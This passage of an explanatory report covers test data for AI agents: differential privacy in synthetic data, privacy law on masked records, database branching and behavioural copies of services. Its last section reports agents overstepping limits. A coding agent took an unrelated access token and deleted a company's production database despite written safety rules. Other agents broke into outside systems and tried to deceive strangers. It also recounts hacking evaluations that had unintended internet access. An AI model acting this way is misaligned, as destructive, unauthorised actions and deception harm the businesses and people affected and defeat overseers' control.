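The shop must also decide what counts as one record. Nnona notes that a privacy guarantee set for one row weakens in proportion to the number of rows a person contributes. If ε is 1 for a single order and a customer can have 20 orders, ε for that customer can reach 20, which gives almost no protection.

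### The cost to rare values and small groups

CoRTeC, Nnona's method, divides people into groups, counts their attributes, adds noise to the counts and releases only the noisy counts. Other programs then generate rows to match. At ε = 2 on Adult, income predictors trained on data from one version of the method did nearly as well as those trained on a real sample of the same size, with a prediction AUC within 0.02 of theirs.

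The noise is the same size for every group, so it distorts the figures for small groups more. When CoRTeC reports what share of a group earns over $50,000 at ε = 2, the error for a group of 150 people has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A true share of 24% could easily appear as 14% or 34%. The error doubles to about 20 points at ε = 1 and reaches 40 at ε = 0.5. For a group of 15,000 at ε = 2, it would be about a tenth of a point. CoRTeC leaves out the rates for groups that appear to have fewer than 150 people. If a category's noisy share is 0.5% or less, CoRTeC gives it a small fixed share, so the synthetic data may include a rare value but not at its real frequency.

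Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) explain in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* that noise is likely to favour large groups over minorities, but that some generators can have the opposite effect.

Nnona's strongest membership attack gained an advantage of at most about 0.05 over guessing, far below the 0.762 that the guarantee permits at ε = 2. The true leak could be larger. Nnona tested thousands of people together, so the average could hide a serious leak about a few unusual people. Yao and colleagues instead retrained the generator with and without each person.

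CoRTeC's experiments also had a privacy gap involving the person from the Netherlands. The research code took its list of allowed countries from the real training data without adding noise, so the Netherlands appeared on the list only if that person's record was in the data. The published version of the code takes the list from a separate description of the table.

Sidorenko and Tiwald tested a simpler protection in TabularARGN, a generator from their employer, MOSTLY AI. It replaces categories that occur fewer than about five to eight times with a common label or a more frequent value, and pulls extreme numbers inwards. They attacked the two most exposed of 1,000 Adult records:

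| Protection | Attack AUC |
|---|---|
| Only the usual measures against overfitting | Up to 0.635 |
| Rare and extreme values replaced | Mostly 0.50 to 0.55 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | About 0.50 to 0.52 |

Replacing rare values therefore worked almost as well as differential privacy on these two records, but it guarantees nothing for the other 998. Sidorenko and Tiwald expect it to reduce accuracy only slightly, though they did not measure this. It could make an agent's test much less useful. If three old accounts have the plan name "premuim" and the billing program fails on them, replacing rare values removes the misspelling that the agent needs to find.

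Synthetic data that imitates the real data more closely can also carry more privacy risk. Du and Li compared eight types of generator on 12 datasets. A diffusion model came closest to the real data but had a serious risk of revealing whether a particular record was in its training data, and adding differential privacy cancelled its advantage. When they required differential privacy, the best statistical methods beat all the neural ones.

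Most of this evidence comes from single tables, but the shop's data links customers to orders. *Finding Connections* (2026) reports that nobody has yet shown an effective attack that exploits such links. Few researchers have tried, so the lack of a known attack is only weak evidence that linked data is safe.

### Refreshing the data every week

Each new release from the same people's records weakens the guarantee because the ε values add up, which is why ε is often called a privacy budget. If the shop fits a new generator every week at ε = 1, a customer whose record is in the data all year has a total ε of 52.

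A more refined rule can give a lower total in exchange for a small chance of failure. *REAEDP* (2026) states it for *k* releases at ε<sub>0</sub> each:

ε = √(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) × ε<sub>0</sub> + *k*ε<sub>0</sub>(e<sup>ε<sub>0</sub></sup> − 1)

where δ′ is the extra chance of failure. With 52 releases at ε<sub>0</sub> = 0.1 and δ′ of one in a million, the total is 4.3 instead of 5.2. At ε<sub>0</sub> = 1 the formula gives about 127, so the plain sum of 52 is the better limit.

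If the weekly ε values are simply added together, the shop could use an ε of only about 0.04 each week to keep the yearly total at 2. Every count would then need 52 times as much noise as in a single release at ε = 2. In CoRTeC, a group would need about 7,800 people instead of 150 to keep the error in its rate at 10 percentage points.

Abandoned attempts also count toward the total. When Nnona reran CoRTeC on a health survey, the program withheld one result because its groups were too small. Nnona still counted up to 2 for that attempt, which brought the rerun's total to as much as 4.

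*Private Synthetic Data Generation for Continuous Data via Adaptive Binning and K-Means* (2026) explains that later analysis of the synthetic data alone uses no more of the privacy budget. The shop could therefore fit its generator once a year, produce new rows from it every week and move the order dates forward to look current. But an agent working on those rows would not see a product the shop began selling last month, or a billing fault that started with it.

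## What do privacy and security rules say about using real data in tests?

A synthetic database may lack the fault a team is looking for, so some teams will want to give an agent masked real records. In the EU, masked records usually still count as personal data, and the team must protect them accordingly. In the US, the federal privacy rule stops covering health records if a clinic removes a fixed list of details or has an expert assess the risk that patients could be identified. A team can use live card numbers in a test environment only if the environment meets the card industry's full security standard.

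These rules differ in force:

| Rule | Force | Real data in tests |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | EU law | Allowed with a legal ground and safeguards. Anonymous data is exempt |
| AI Act | EU law, still being phased in | Sensitive data may be used to correct bias only if other data will not do |
| HIPAA | US federal law for healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors | De-identified records are exempt |
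| PCI DSS | Mainly contracts with banks and card networks | Live card numbers only where the full standard applies |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Masking, separate environments and protected test data |

### Anonymous and pseudonymised data

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, covers information about any identified or identifiable person. Pseudonymised data hides who each person is, but someone with additional information, such as a key or a lookup table, can still link it to them. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which nobody can realistically link to a person. The shop's keyed surrogates are a form of pseudonymisation, because the shop can use its key to find Ruth Okafor's row.

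The GDPR does not ban the use of real data in tests. In *Digi* (case C-77/21, 2022), an internet provider had copied customers' data into a test database after a server fault. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company may do this if the testing is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, but must not keep the copy longer than the testing requires. A team should therefore set a deletion date when it makes a copy for an agent.

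Data can be anonymous even if there is some chance of identifying a person from it, but under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), that chance must be insignificant in practice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, proposes three criteria: nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person from it. Data that meets all three is safely anonymous, while data that fails any of them needs further analysis. A masked table with a row for every customer may well fail the first.

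A dataset counts as anonymous only if every person in it is protected. If a few unusual customers remain identifiable, the shop must treat the whole table as personal data unless it handles their rows separately. The EDPB also recommends repeating the assessment from time to time, because identification gets easier as technology improves.

These guidelines are a draft, and the public consultation on them ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The final version will still be the regulators' interpretation of the law, which a court can reject.

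### EDPS v SRB

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular about possible compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several of the shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, but the General Court annulled the EDPS's decision.

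On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises its findings:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, so the EDPS did not have to examine the content, purpose or effect of each comment.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case. Pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying the people concerned.
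- The SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether it could identify them when it collected the comments. What Deloitte could do later made no difference.

The ruling concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in identical terms. A shop that plans to send masked orders to a model provider should therefore tell customers about that kind of recipient when it collects their data, even if the provider could never identify them.

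The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* came out for consultation eight months before the ruling. They treat pseudonymised data as personal even when a different organisation holds the additional information, which is hard to reconcile with the court's second finding. The EDPB is still revising them, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* describes a meeting with 115 participants about the changes. The draft's practical advice still makes sense. It recommends deciding who must not be able to identify people, then keeping the key and other identifying information from those parties.

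### The proposed new definition of personal data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. Information would not be personal for an organisation that could not realistically identify the person, even if somebody else, such as a later recipient of the data, could.

The second part goes further than the EDPB's reading of the case law. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, if an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data to somebody who may be able to identify the people in it, the data is personal for both the organisation and the recipient. Under the Commission's text, a model provider could ignore what its own subcontractors were able to find out.

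The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed in October 2026 to reject the change and keep the present definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the Council wants new wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable. An earlier Council working paper proposed that the EDPB issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents other organisations from identifying people.

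The Council and the European Parliament cannot begin negotiations until the Parliament has its own position. *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reports that Marina Kaljurand, one of the members drafting that position, also opposes amending the definition. *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported in December 2026 that the Parliament had paused its talks because its largest political group was divided. The existing definition therefore still applies, and a team should not plan around the Commission's version.

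### Sensitive data for correcting bias

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, in its 2024 text, lets the provider of a high-risk AI system use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The provider may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The provider must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected.

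This permission is under revision. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Council and Parliament provisionally agreed on 7 May 2026 to amend the AI Act, including the dates from which the high-risk rules apply. iubenda's *April 28 trilogue is days away* lists the use of sensitive data for bias correction among the points under negotiation in April, so a team should check the amended text before relying on the 2024 wording. The 2024 permission does not cover ordinary debugging, so a clinic could not use it to justify showing patient records to an agent that repairs its booking program.

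### HIPAA's two methods

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, exempts de-identified records and gives two ways to produce them. The first, known as Safe Harbor, requires the removal of 18 kinds of identifier belonging to patients and to their relatives, employers and household members:

- names, places smaller than a state, and dates other than years, along with ages over 89;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and internet addresses;
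- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers;
- vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, biometric identifiers and full-face photographs;
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The first three digits of a postcode may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. In the second method, expert determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge assesses the data and documents the result.

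| | Safe Harbor | Expert determination |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The 18 identifiers are gone, and the clinic has no actual knowledge that the rest could identify someone | The risk that an expected recipient could identify someone is very small |
| Exact visit dates | Not allowed | Allowed if the risk stays very small |
| Surrogates calculated from patient numbers | Not allowed, although unrelated random codes are | Allowed if the recipient does not get the key |
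| Other information the recipient could find | Matters only if the clinic actually knows it would identify someone | Part of the assessment |

Safe Harbor is easier to apply, but it takes little account of what modern agents can do. Under guidance from the US health department, knowing about re-identification studies does not by itself give a clinic "actual knowledge" about its own data. A clinic could read that agents had identified people from masked text and still satisfy the rule. Expert determination fits agents better because the expert must consider the recipient, and a recipient with web search poses a greater risk than one without.

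### Payment cards and general security

PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, binds most businesses through their contracts with banks and card networks. Nevada also requires it by law. Requirement 6.5.5 of version 4 bans live card numbers from pre-production environments, such as development and staging, unless they are part of the protected card-data environment and meet all applicable requirements.

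Few teams would want to meet that condition for an agent's test database. If the agent read live numbers, the model provider would be handling card data too. Payment companies publish test card numbers that pass the usual checksum, so teams can normally use those instead. A team that wants to keep a link to the real card needs more than a plain hash, because since March 2025 the standard has required a secret key for hashes that make stored card numbers unreadable.

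ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Three controls in its 2022 edition apply directly to test data:

- **8.11, data masking:** the organisation masks data according to its own policies and the applicable law.
- **8.31, separate environments:** it separates and secures development, testing and production.
- **8.33, test information:** it selects, protects and manages test data appropriately.

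The companion guide, ISO/IEC 27002, recommends that organisations separately approve each copying of live data into a test environment, log the copying, and delete the data after the test. An organisation can exclude a control if it justifies the decision, and a certificate does not establish that any particular table is anonymous.

### A masked clinic database

Suppose a clinic's booking program sends some patients two reminders for the same visit. The clinic asks an agent to find out why, and the agent uses a model run by an outside company. A masking proxy replaces names and patient numbers with keyed surrogates, and only the clinic has the key. The model receives rows like these:

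| patient | born | postcode | visit | diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3307 | 1962 | 90415 | 2026-05-11 | high blood pressure |
| 3312 | 1987 | 90412 | 2026-05-12 | Wilson's disease |

If the clinic is in the EU, the rows are personal data for the clinic. Destroying the key would not change this while the clinic kept its original records, because it could match the rows to those records by visit date and diagnosis.

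Whether the rows are personal data for the model provider depends first on its role. A provider that only processes the rows on the clinic's instructions is a processor under the GDPR. The EDPB assesses a processor's data from the point of view of the organisation that gives the instructions. In its example, a retailer sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The records are personal data for the agency too, because the retailer can identify the customers. By the same reasoning, the clinic's rows are personal data for the model provider, even though the provider has no key.

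The clinic then needs a processor contract with the provider, a legal ground for using health data in this way and, if the rows leave the EU, a valid basis for the transfer. The EDPB derives its view of processors from the purpose of the GDPR, arguing that an organisation could otherwise escape its duties by outsourcing the work. The reasoning is sensible, but a court could disagree.

The answer can differ for an organisation that decides for itself how to use the data. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends patient records without names to an independent research institute. Whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on whether it can identify the patients. The same would apply to a model provider that used the clinic's rows for its own purposes, such as training a model. The clinic would still need a legal ground for sharing them.

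| Who receives the rows | Are they personal data for the recipient? |
|---|---|
| A model provider acting on the clinic's instructions, without the key | Yes, on the EDPB's view |
| An independent institute with the key | Yes |
| An independent institute without the key, but with a realistic way to identify a patient | Yes |
| An independent institute with no realistic way to identify anyone, directly or through others | No |

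Keeping the key secret may not be enough to protect the identity of someone like patient 3312, who has Wilson's disease. The disease affects roughly one person in 30,000. If 10,000 people live in the patient's postcode, about 0.3 cases would be expected there, so this patient is probably the only one. A patients' forum post mentioning the town and the disease could reveal who it is.

The EDPB gives limited weight to a provider's contractual promise not to identify anybody. Such a promise does not count as a legal prohibition and should only supplement technical measures such as blocking web search. The EDPB also warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive to identify people, since identification can happen by accident. The clinic's security matters too, because the data would be personal for thieves who could both intercept the rows and break into the server that holds the key.

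In the US, these rows would fail Safe Harbor because they contain full postcodes, exact visit dates and surrogates calculated from patient numbers. The clinic could shorten the postcodes and replace the surrogates with random codes, but cutting each visit date to the year might hide the fault. An expert might allow the clinic to shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which would preserve the intervals between bookings and reminders. Otherwise, the clinic can send the records as protected health information under a business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires with such a provider. The clinic would still need this agreement if it kept the key, because the US health department treats a cloud company that stores encrypted patient records as a business associate even if the company cannot decrypt them.

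In either country, the clinic could leave out the diagnosis, birth year and postcode, because the agent needs only the bookings and reminders to find the duplicate. If the clinic also takes card payments, it should leave out that table or fill it with test numbers. In the EU, the remaining rows would still be personal data for the clinic, but a stranger would find it much harder to connect them to a patient, and would learn less if they did.

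## How do database copies and branches let agents make changes safely?

The clinic's agent can find the cause of the duplicate reminders by reading masked rows, but it has to change rows to test a repair. It can make those changes in a replica, which is a separate database. If the repair deletes the wrong bookings, the clinic can delete the replica, and no patient loses an appointment.

### Copies, snapshots and transactions

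Suppose the shop's agent needs to cancel order 7004, the second charge for Ruth Okafor's desk lamp, and check that the billing program then calculates the right total. The simplest replica is a full copy of the database, which duplicates every row. The agent can change anything in the copy without affecting the original, but each copy needs as much storage as the original, and copying a large database takes a long time.

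A snapshot is a read-only record of the database at one moment. The agent can't cancel the order in a snapshot, but the team can use it to restore the database or start a writable replica.

A transaction is a group of changes that a database applies together or not at all. The agent could open one, cancel the order, check the new total and roll the change back. This happens in the live database, so a mistaken command to commit would make the cancellation real. Agents are also slow by database standards. While the model works out its next step, the open transaction can block other users from changing the same row, and it stops the database from clearing out old row versions. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) adds that transactions do not provide lasting, named alternatives that an agent can switch between and later merge.

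### How a branch handles one order

A branch is a replica that shares unchanged storage with its source. Databases keep rows in fixed-size blocks called pages, which are 8 KB each in PostgreSQL. In a simple design, the cancellation would go like this:

1. **Create.** The database records that the branch starts from production's current state. It copies no rows.
2. **Read.** The agent asks for order 7004, and the database fetches it from the same page that production uses.
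3. **Change.** The agent marks the order as cancelled. The database writes a new copy of that page with the change in it and links the branch to the new page. Production still uses the old one.
4. **Discard.** If the repair fails, the team deletes the branch, and the database can free the changed page.
5. **Merge.** If the repair works, the database applies the branch's changes to production.

This technique is known as copy-on-write. Merging is the hardest step because production may have changed in the meantime. The usual solution is a three-way merge, which compares each row on the branch and in production with the row as it was when the branch began:

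| Where the row has changed since then | What the merge does |
|---|---|
| Only on the branch | Takes the branch's version |
| Only in production | Keeps production's version |
| In both, in the same way | Keeps the shared version |
| In both, in different ways | Reports a conflict |

*Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds branches and merges of this kind to the MatrixOne database. When there is a conflict, the user can stop the merge, keep production's row or take the branch's row. Git4Data compares whole rows, so it reports a conflict even if the agent changed only the order's status and a staff member changed only its delivery date.

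A merge without conflicts can still be wrong. If the agent refunds order 7004 on the branch while a member of staff refunds order 7003 in production, the two changes affect different rows, so the merge accepts both and Ruth gets both lamps free. Gou and colleagues list such clashes as an open problem.

Some products, such as Neon's hosted PostgreSQL databases, let users create branches but not merge them. Neon's customers test a change on a branch and then run the same change on production.

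### How much storage branches save

Suppose 50 agents each need their own version of a 100 GB database, and each one changes 1,000 pages:

| | Calculation | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 full copies | 50 × 100 GB | 5 TB |
| 50 branches | 50 × 1,000 × 8 KB | About 0.4 GB |

The 0.4 GB is in addition to the original 100 GB. It excludes overhead, such as the records that link each branch to its pages and the old data the database must keep while a branch uses it.

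The saving depends on how many pages an agent changes, not just how many rows. If 40 orders fit on a page, 1,000 neighbouring orders fill 25 pages, but 1,000 scattered ones could be on 1,000 different pages. A repair that rewrites a whole table copies nearly all of it. In one test by Ang and colleagues, workers added columns to tables and filled them in. This took 4.0 GB of extra storage on Neon and 93 MB on Dolt, another branching database, although Neon had completed only a quarter of the work. The researchers warn that Neon's storage figures are rough.

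### Masking a branch and keeping it fresh

A branch protects the original database from damage, but it contains the same private data unless the team masks it first. Neon's *Data anonymization* describes how to mask a branch, and the order of the steps matters:

1. The team creates a branch from production. It now holds real data.
2. The team sets a masking rule for each sensitive column.
3. Neon overwrites those values on the branch and blocks connections to it until it has finished.
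4. The team checks the result and only then gives the agent a password for the branch.

According to Neon, a single request can create the branch, set the masking rules and start the masking. The agent should not hold the key that allows such requests, because it could use the same key to create an unmasked branch. Neon also warns that if a team masks an ordinary branch itself, resetting that branch brings back the original data. Neon's *Data anonymization API reference* states that customers cannot restore branches made with the masking feature.

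Masking also reduces the storage that branches save, because it rewrites every page that holds a masked value. If the customers and orders tables fill 20 GB, masking them separately on 50 branches could add 1 TB. A team could avoid this by masking one branch and creating the agents' branches from it, if the product allows that.

Like any static copy, a masked branch goes out of date. Running the masking again doesn't update the data; it only masks the masked values a second time. To get newer production data, the team has to create and mask a new branch, and any unfinished work stays on the old one. Each new branch also needs masking rules for any columns added to production since the last one. When a program adds a rule through Neon's interface, it must send all the existing rules too, because the new list replaces the old one and any column left out loses its rule.

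The team also has to delete old branches to comply with the *Digi* ruling. By default, branches created in Neon's web console expire after a day, but those created by a program do not expire.

PostgreSQL Anonymizer's *Anonymous Replica* describes a way to keep masked data current. The production database continuously sends its changes to a second database, which masks each row as it arrives. The real values travel over the connection and may appear in the second database's logs, and the owner of that database can turn the masking off. The agent therefore needs a separate, read-only account, and it would need a branch or copy of the masked database to test a repair. Structural changes do not carry over, so if the shop adds a column, someone must add it to the second database by hand.

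### How heavily agents use branches

Agents appear to use branches far more than people do. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as humans and made 50 times as many rollbacks. The paper gives these figures in one sentence, without explaining how they were counted or what work the agents and people were doing, so they are best read as a sign of a large difference.

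The same researchers tested whether it helps an agent to try so many alternatives. When two language models answered questions by querying a database, their success rates rose by between 14% and 70% as they made more attempts. These tasks only read data. An agent that tries several ways of changing data needs a fresh starting state for each attempt, which a branch provides.

### BranchBench

Ang and colleagues built BranchBench to measure whether databases could cope with such use. Its workers are scripted programs with no language model. Each one repeatedly creates a branch, changes it, runs queries to judge the result and sometimes deletes the branch. There are five workloads:

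| Workload | What each branch is for | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | Changing tables and data, then running tests | 100 |
| Failure reproduction | Replaying part of the transaction history to find the change that caused a fault | 10 |
| Data cleaning | Trying one way of correcting suspect values | 200 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Adding one decision to a plan, such as which warehouse ships an order | 1,000 |
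| Simulation | Playing out one random future, such as 30 days of orders | 1,000 |

No system finished all five within the limit of two hours per workload:

| System | Finished | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Neon | Failure reproduction | No more than 20 live branches at once |
| Dolt | Software development, failure reproduction, data cleaning | Reads slowed down as branches and changes built up |
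| Tiger Data | Failure reproduction | Slow branch creation and limits on requests |
| Xata | None | Slow branch creation, then loss of access to the service |
| PostgreSQL file copies | Failure reproduction, simulation | Nobody may be connected to the source during copying |
| PostgreSQL transactions | Failure reproduction, simulation | Cannot keep several branches open |

Neon completed 33 of the 1,000 steps in the tree search, and Dolt completed 170. The two have opposite strengths because of how they store branches. Neon keeps a log of changes from which it can rebuild any page, and gives every branch its own computing resources. Queries are fast, but creating a branch took 25 times as long as on Dolt, and switching to one took 1,500 times as long. Dolt stores the database as a tree of small chunks, so a new branch is only a new pointer into the tree. But reads must search the tree, so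 they took 5 to 4,000 times as long.

Some of these obstacles come more from the companies' terms of service than from the technology. Neon capped the number of live branches, and Xata disabled the researchers' access during the experiments. Ang and colleagues ran Dolt on their own machine but used Neon over a network, so part of Neon's delay came from the network. The results are stronger evidence of what a customer could do with these products at the time than of what each design could achieve.

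### Results since BranchBench

Git4Data greatly reduces the time and storage needed to create a branch. Its database, MatrixOne, never overwrites stored data, so a new branch needs only a list of the existing files. Gou and colleagues branched a large test table in 0.2 seconds using 314 KB of storage, while a full copy took 115 seconds and 34 GB. On four of BranchBench's workloads, Git4Data was 8 to 19 times as fast as DoltDB, a version of Dolt. When 1,000 simulated agents each branched the database and carried out one step, Git4Data finished in 400 seconds, while DoltDB did not finish in two hours. With ten times as much data, Git4Data took 600 seconds.

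The 1,000-agent test measures how fast the database handles branches. Its agents are BranchBench's scripted workers, so it includes no mistaken decisions by a model. In BranchBench's simulation, each worker deletes its branch at the end, so nobody has to reconcile 1,000 sets of changes. The other four workloads used five workers with 20 steps each, which makes the tree search a tenth of its original size. Gou and colleagues had a much more powerful server than Ang and colleagues and did not rerun Neon, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Gou and colleagues have not yet tested Git4Data on real agents' production work.

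Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos*, ran the tree search with 1,000 branches and finished all five workloads. Chronos is a layer that adds branching to existing databases by numbering them. Suppose order 7004 is valid for numbers 0 to 99. A new branch receives 10 to 49, and production continues with 50 to 99. When the agent cancels the order on the branch, Chronos stores two facts:

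- the original order is valid for 0 to 9 and 50 to 99;
- the cancelled order is valid for 10 to 49.

Chronos adds a condition to every query so that it returns only the version of each row valid for that branch's number. Reads therefore take about the same time however many branches exist, but writes create extra row versions. Changing a table's structure can also force Chronos to copy the whole table.

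A setup that cloned PostgreSQL databases on a copy-on-write file system also finished all five workloads, though it took 16.7 times as long as Chronos on the tree search. Cloning a PostgreSQL database therefore does not have to fail the way file copies did in the original benchmark.

### What a database branch leaves out

If the shop's agent can use other systems while it works on a branch, deleting the branch does not undo what it did there:

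| System | What remains after the team deletes the branch |
|---|---|
| Email | Ruth has already received the message |
| Payments | The refund has already left the shop's account |
| Job queue | A queued job still runs and may look for a row that no longer exists |
| Cache | The website may go on showing the cancelled order |
| Permissions | Access that the agent granted in the company's sign-in system stays in force |
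| Courier's booking service | The collection is still booked |

Even on one machine, the agent's work may depend on more than the database. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that uses a running Python program to examine a database. If the agent branches only the database, the program keeps outdated information about the database's tables. If it branches only the program, both copies of the program change the same database. The researchers argue that a branch has to include everything the work depends on, such as open files and the program's memory.

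Merging changes to several systems separately can leave the systems inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues had 32 agents investigate incidents at the same time. Each agent wrote a report to a file, recorded it in a database and added it to a search index. When the three systems merged their changes independently, only 10 of the 32 investigations finished without an inconsistency, such as a report with no matching database record. Chronos caused no inconsistencies, because it prepares the changes in every system and then makes them all visible in one step. This works only if every query goes through Chronos.

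Services owned by other companies usually offer no branches, but some let a program reverse a change with a second action, such as cancelling a booking. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records these reversing actions as the agent works and runs them when the agent returns to an earlier state. Cancelling may still cost a fee, and no second action can unsend an email. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups related steps, such as the bookings for one trip and the email that confirms them, and holds irreversible actions until the rest of their group has succeeded. In the paper's test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. The method works only if somebody has correctly labelled the action as irreversible.

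Returning to an earlier state can also cause an agent to repeat an action. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, describe an agent that buys a laptop for a school. It saves its state, gets approval for one purchase and authorises payment to a supplier. If it then restores the saved state to compare another supplier, that state has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or also pay the second supplier. The record of such actions has to stay outside the state that the agent can restore.

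These protections are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state over time, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined included a way to roll back changes.

### Behavioural copies of outside services

Holding back a refund request keeps the money safe, but the agent doesn't see how the payment service would have responded. A behavioural copy is a program that imitates a service's responses, so the agent can send the request and handle the reply. Era's simulators, described earlier, supply a fictional company's records for agents to read, but a behavioural copy also has to react correctly when the agent changes something.

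*Digital Twin Universe*, by the software company StrongDM, describes copies of the sign-in service Okta, the project tracker Jira, Slack, and Google's Docs, Drive and Sheets. StrongDM uses them to test agent-written software that manages people's access to such services. The company can run thousands of test scenarios an hour without reaching the real services' usage limits, and can test failures that would be dangerous on a live service.

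According to Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, the team made the copies by giving coding agents a service's public documentation and having them write a program that accepted the same requests. The team then used the service's popular client libraries, the ready-made code other programs use to connect to it, to test the copy's compatibility. If a library works with the real Slack but fails with the copy, the copy has an error.

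The libraries provide a partly independent check. If an agent misreads the documentation, it may build the same mistake into both the copy and the software under test, and the two will then work together despite the mistake. A library that many people already use with the real service is less likely to contain that mistake, but it tests only the functions it includes.

StrongDM also compares its copies with the live services until it stops finding differences. A team can do this by sending the same requests to the copy and to a test account on the real service. For the shop's payment service, the comparison might look like this:

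| Request | Real service's test account | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 48.00 for order 7004 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Send the same refund again | Rejected, already refunded | Accepted |
| Refund an order that does not exist | Rejected, order not found | Rejected, order not found |

The second row shows a serious fault in the copy, because an agent tested on it could refund Ruth twice without seeing an error. The comparison program has to ignore expected differences, such as times and reference numbers.

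A copy that matches the real service today can drift when the service changes, so the team should repeat the comparison on a schedule and whenever the service or its client library has a new version. The team can also add a request to the list for each fault found in production. StrongDM's account shows that a small team can build such copies, but not how accurate they are, because StrongDM has not published how many differences it found or how often its copies drift.

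## What goes wrong when a test environment can reach real systems?

A copy of the payment service protects Ruth Okafor's money only if the agent cannot also reach the real service. Calling an environment "staging", or telling an agent that it is in a simulation, does not change which systems the agent's requests reach. In 2026, agents working on test tasks deleted a company's live data, broke into other organisations' systems and tried to deceive strangers. Each time, the agent had a credential or a network connection that worked on real systems.

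### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings and payments. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion of its production database to 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, described it about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

1. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it found that a credential did not match.
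2. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. The token also worked for deleting volumes, and the volume that the agent deleted held production data.

The deletion took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the explanation from Replit's agent, this is weak evidence of the cause. The token's powers are much better established, because Railway confirmed them in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts differ on other points:

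| | Crane, before the recovery | Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token had full powers, and customers could not limit them | This token covered the whole account. Narrower ones existed, but the set-up process did not make the choice obvious |
| Deletion | Immediate, with no confirmation | Immediate through the programming interface, although the web dashboard delayed the same action by 48 hours |
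| Backups | Stored in the same volume and deleted with it | The deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site |
| Data | Restored from a three-month-old backup, with everything since then missing | All recovered |

Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware. By then the rental businesses had spent a Saturday serving customers whose bookings they could not see, and Crane had been rebuilding records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

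Other customers cannot count on the same rescue. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a running database asked for similar help. The customer was told that Railway keeps safeguards against losing a whole volume, and that this was a very different situation.

Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions through its programming interface too. The token problem is harder to fix because most of Railway's token types limit where a token works, such as one project or environment, but not what it can do there. A token limited to staging should have failed on a production volume, but it could still have deleted everything in staging. Crane had also given the agent written safety rules, which did not stop it.

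### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can hack. In an exercise called capture the flag, a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic switches off the filters that normally block such work, so the environment has to contain the model.

In the exercises that went wrong, the prompt stated that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did not state which systems belonged to the exercise. The model did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments.

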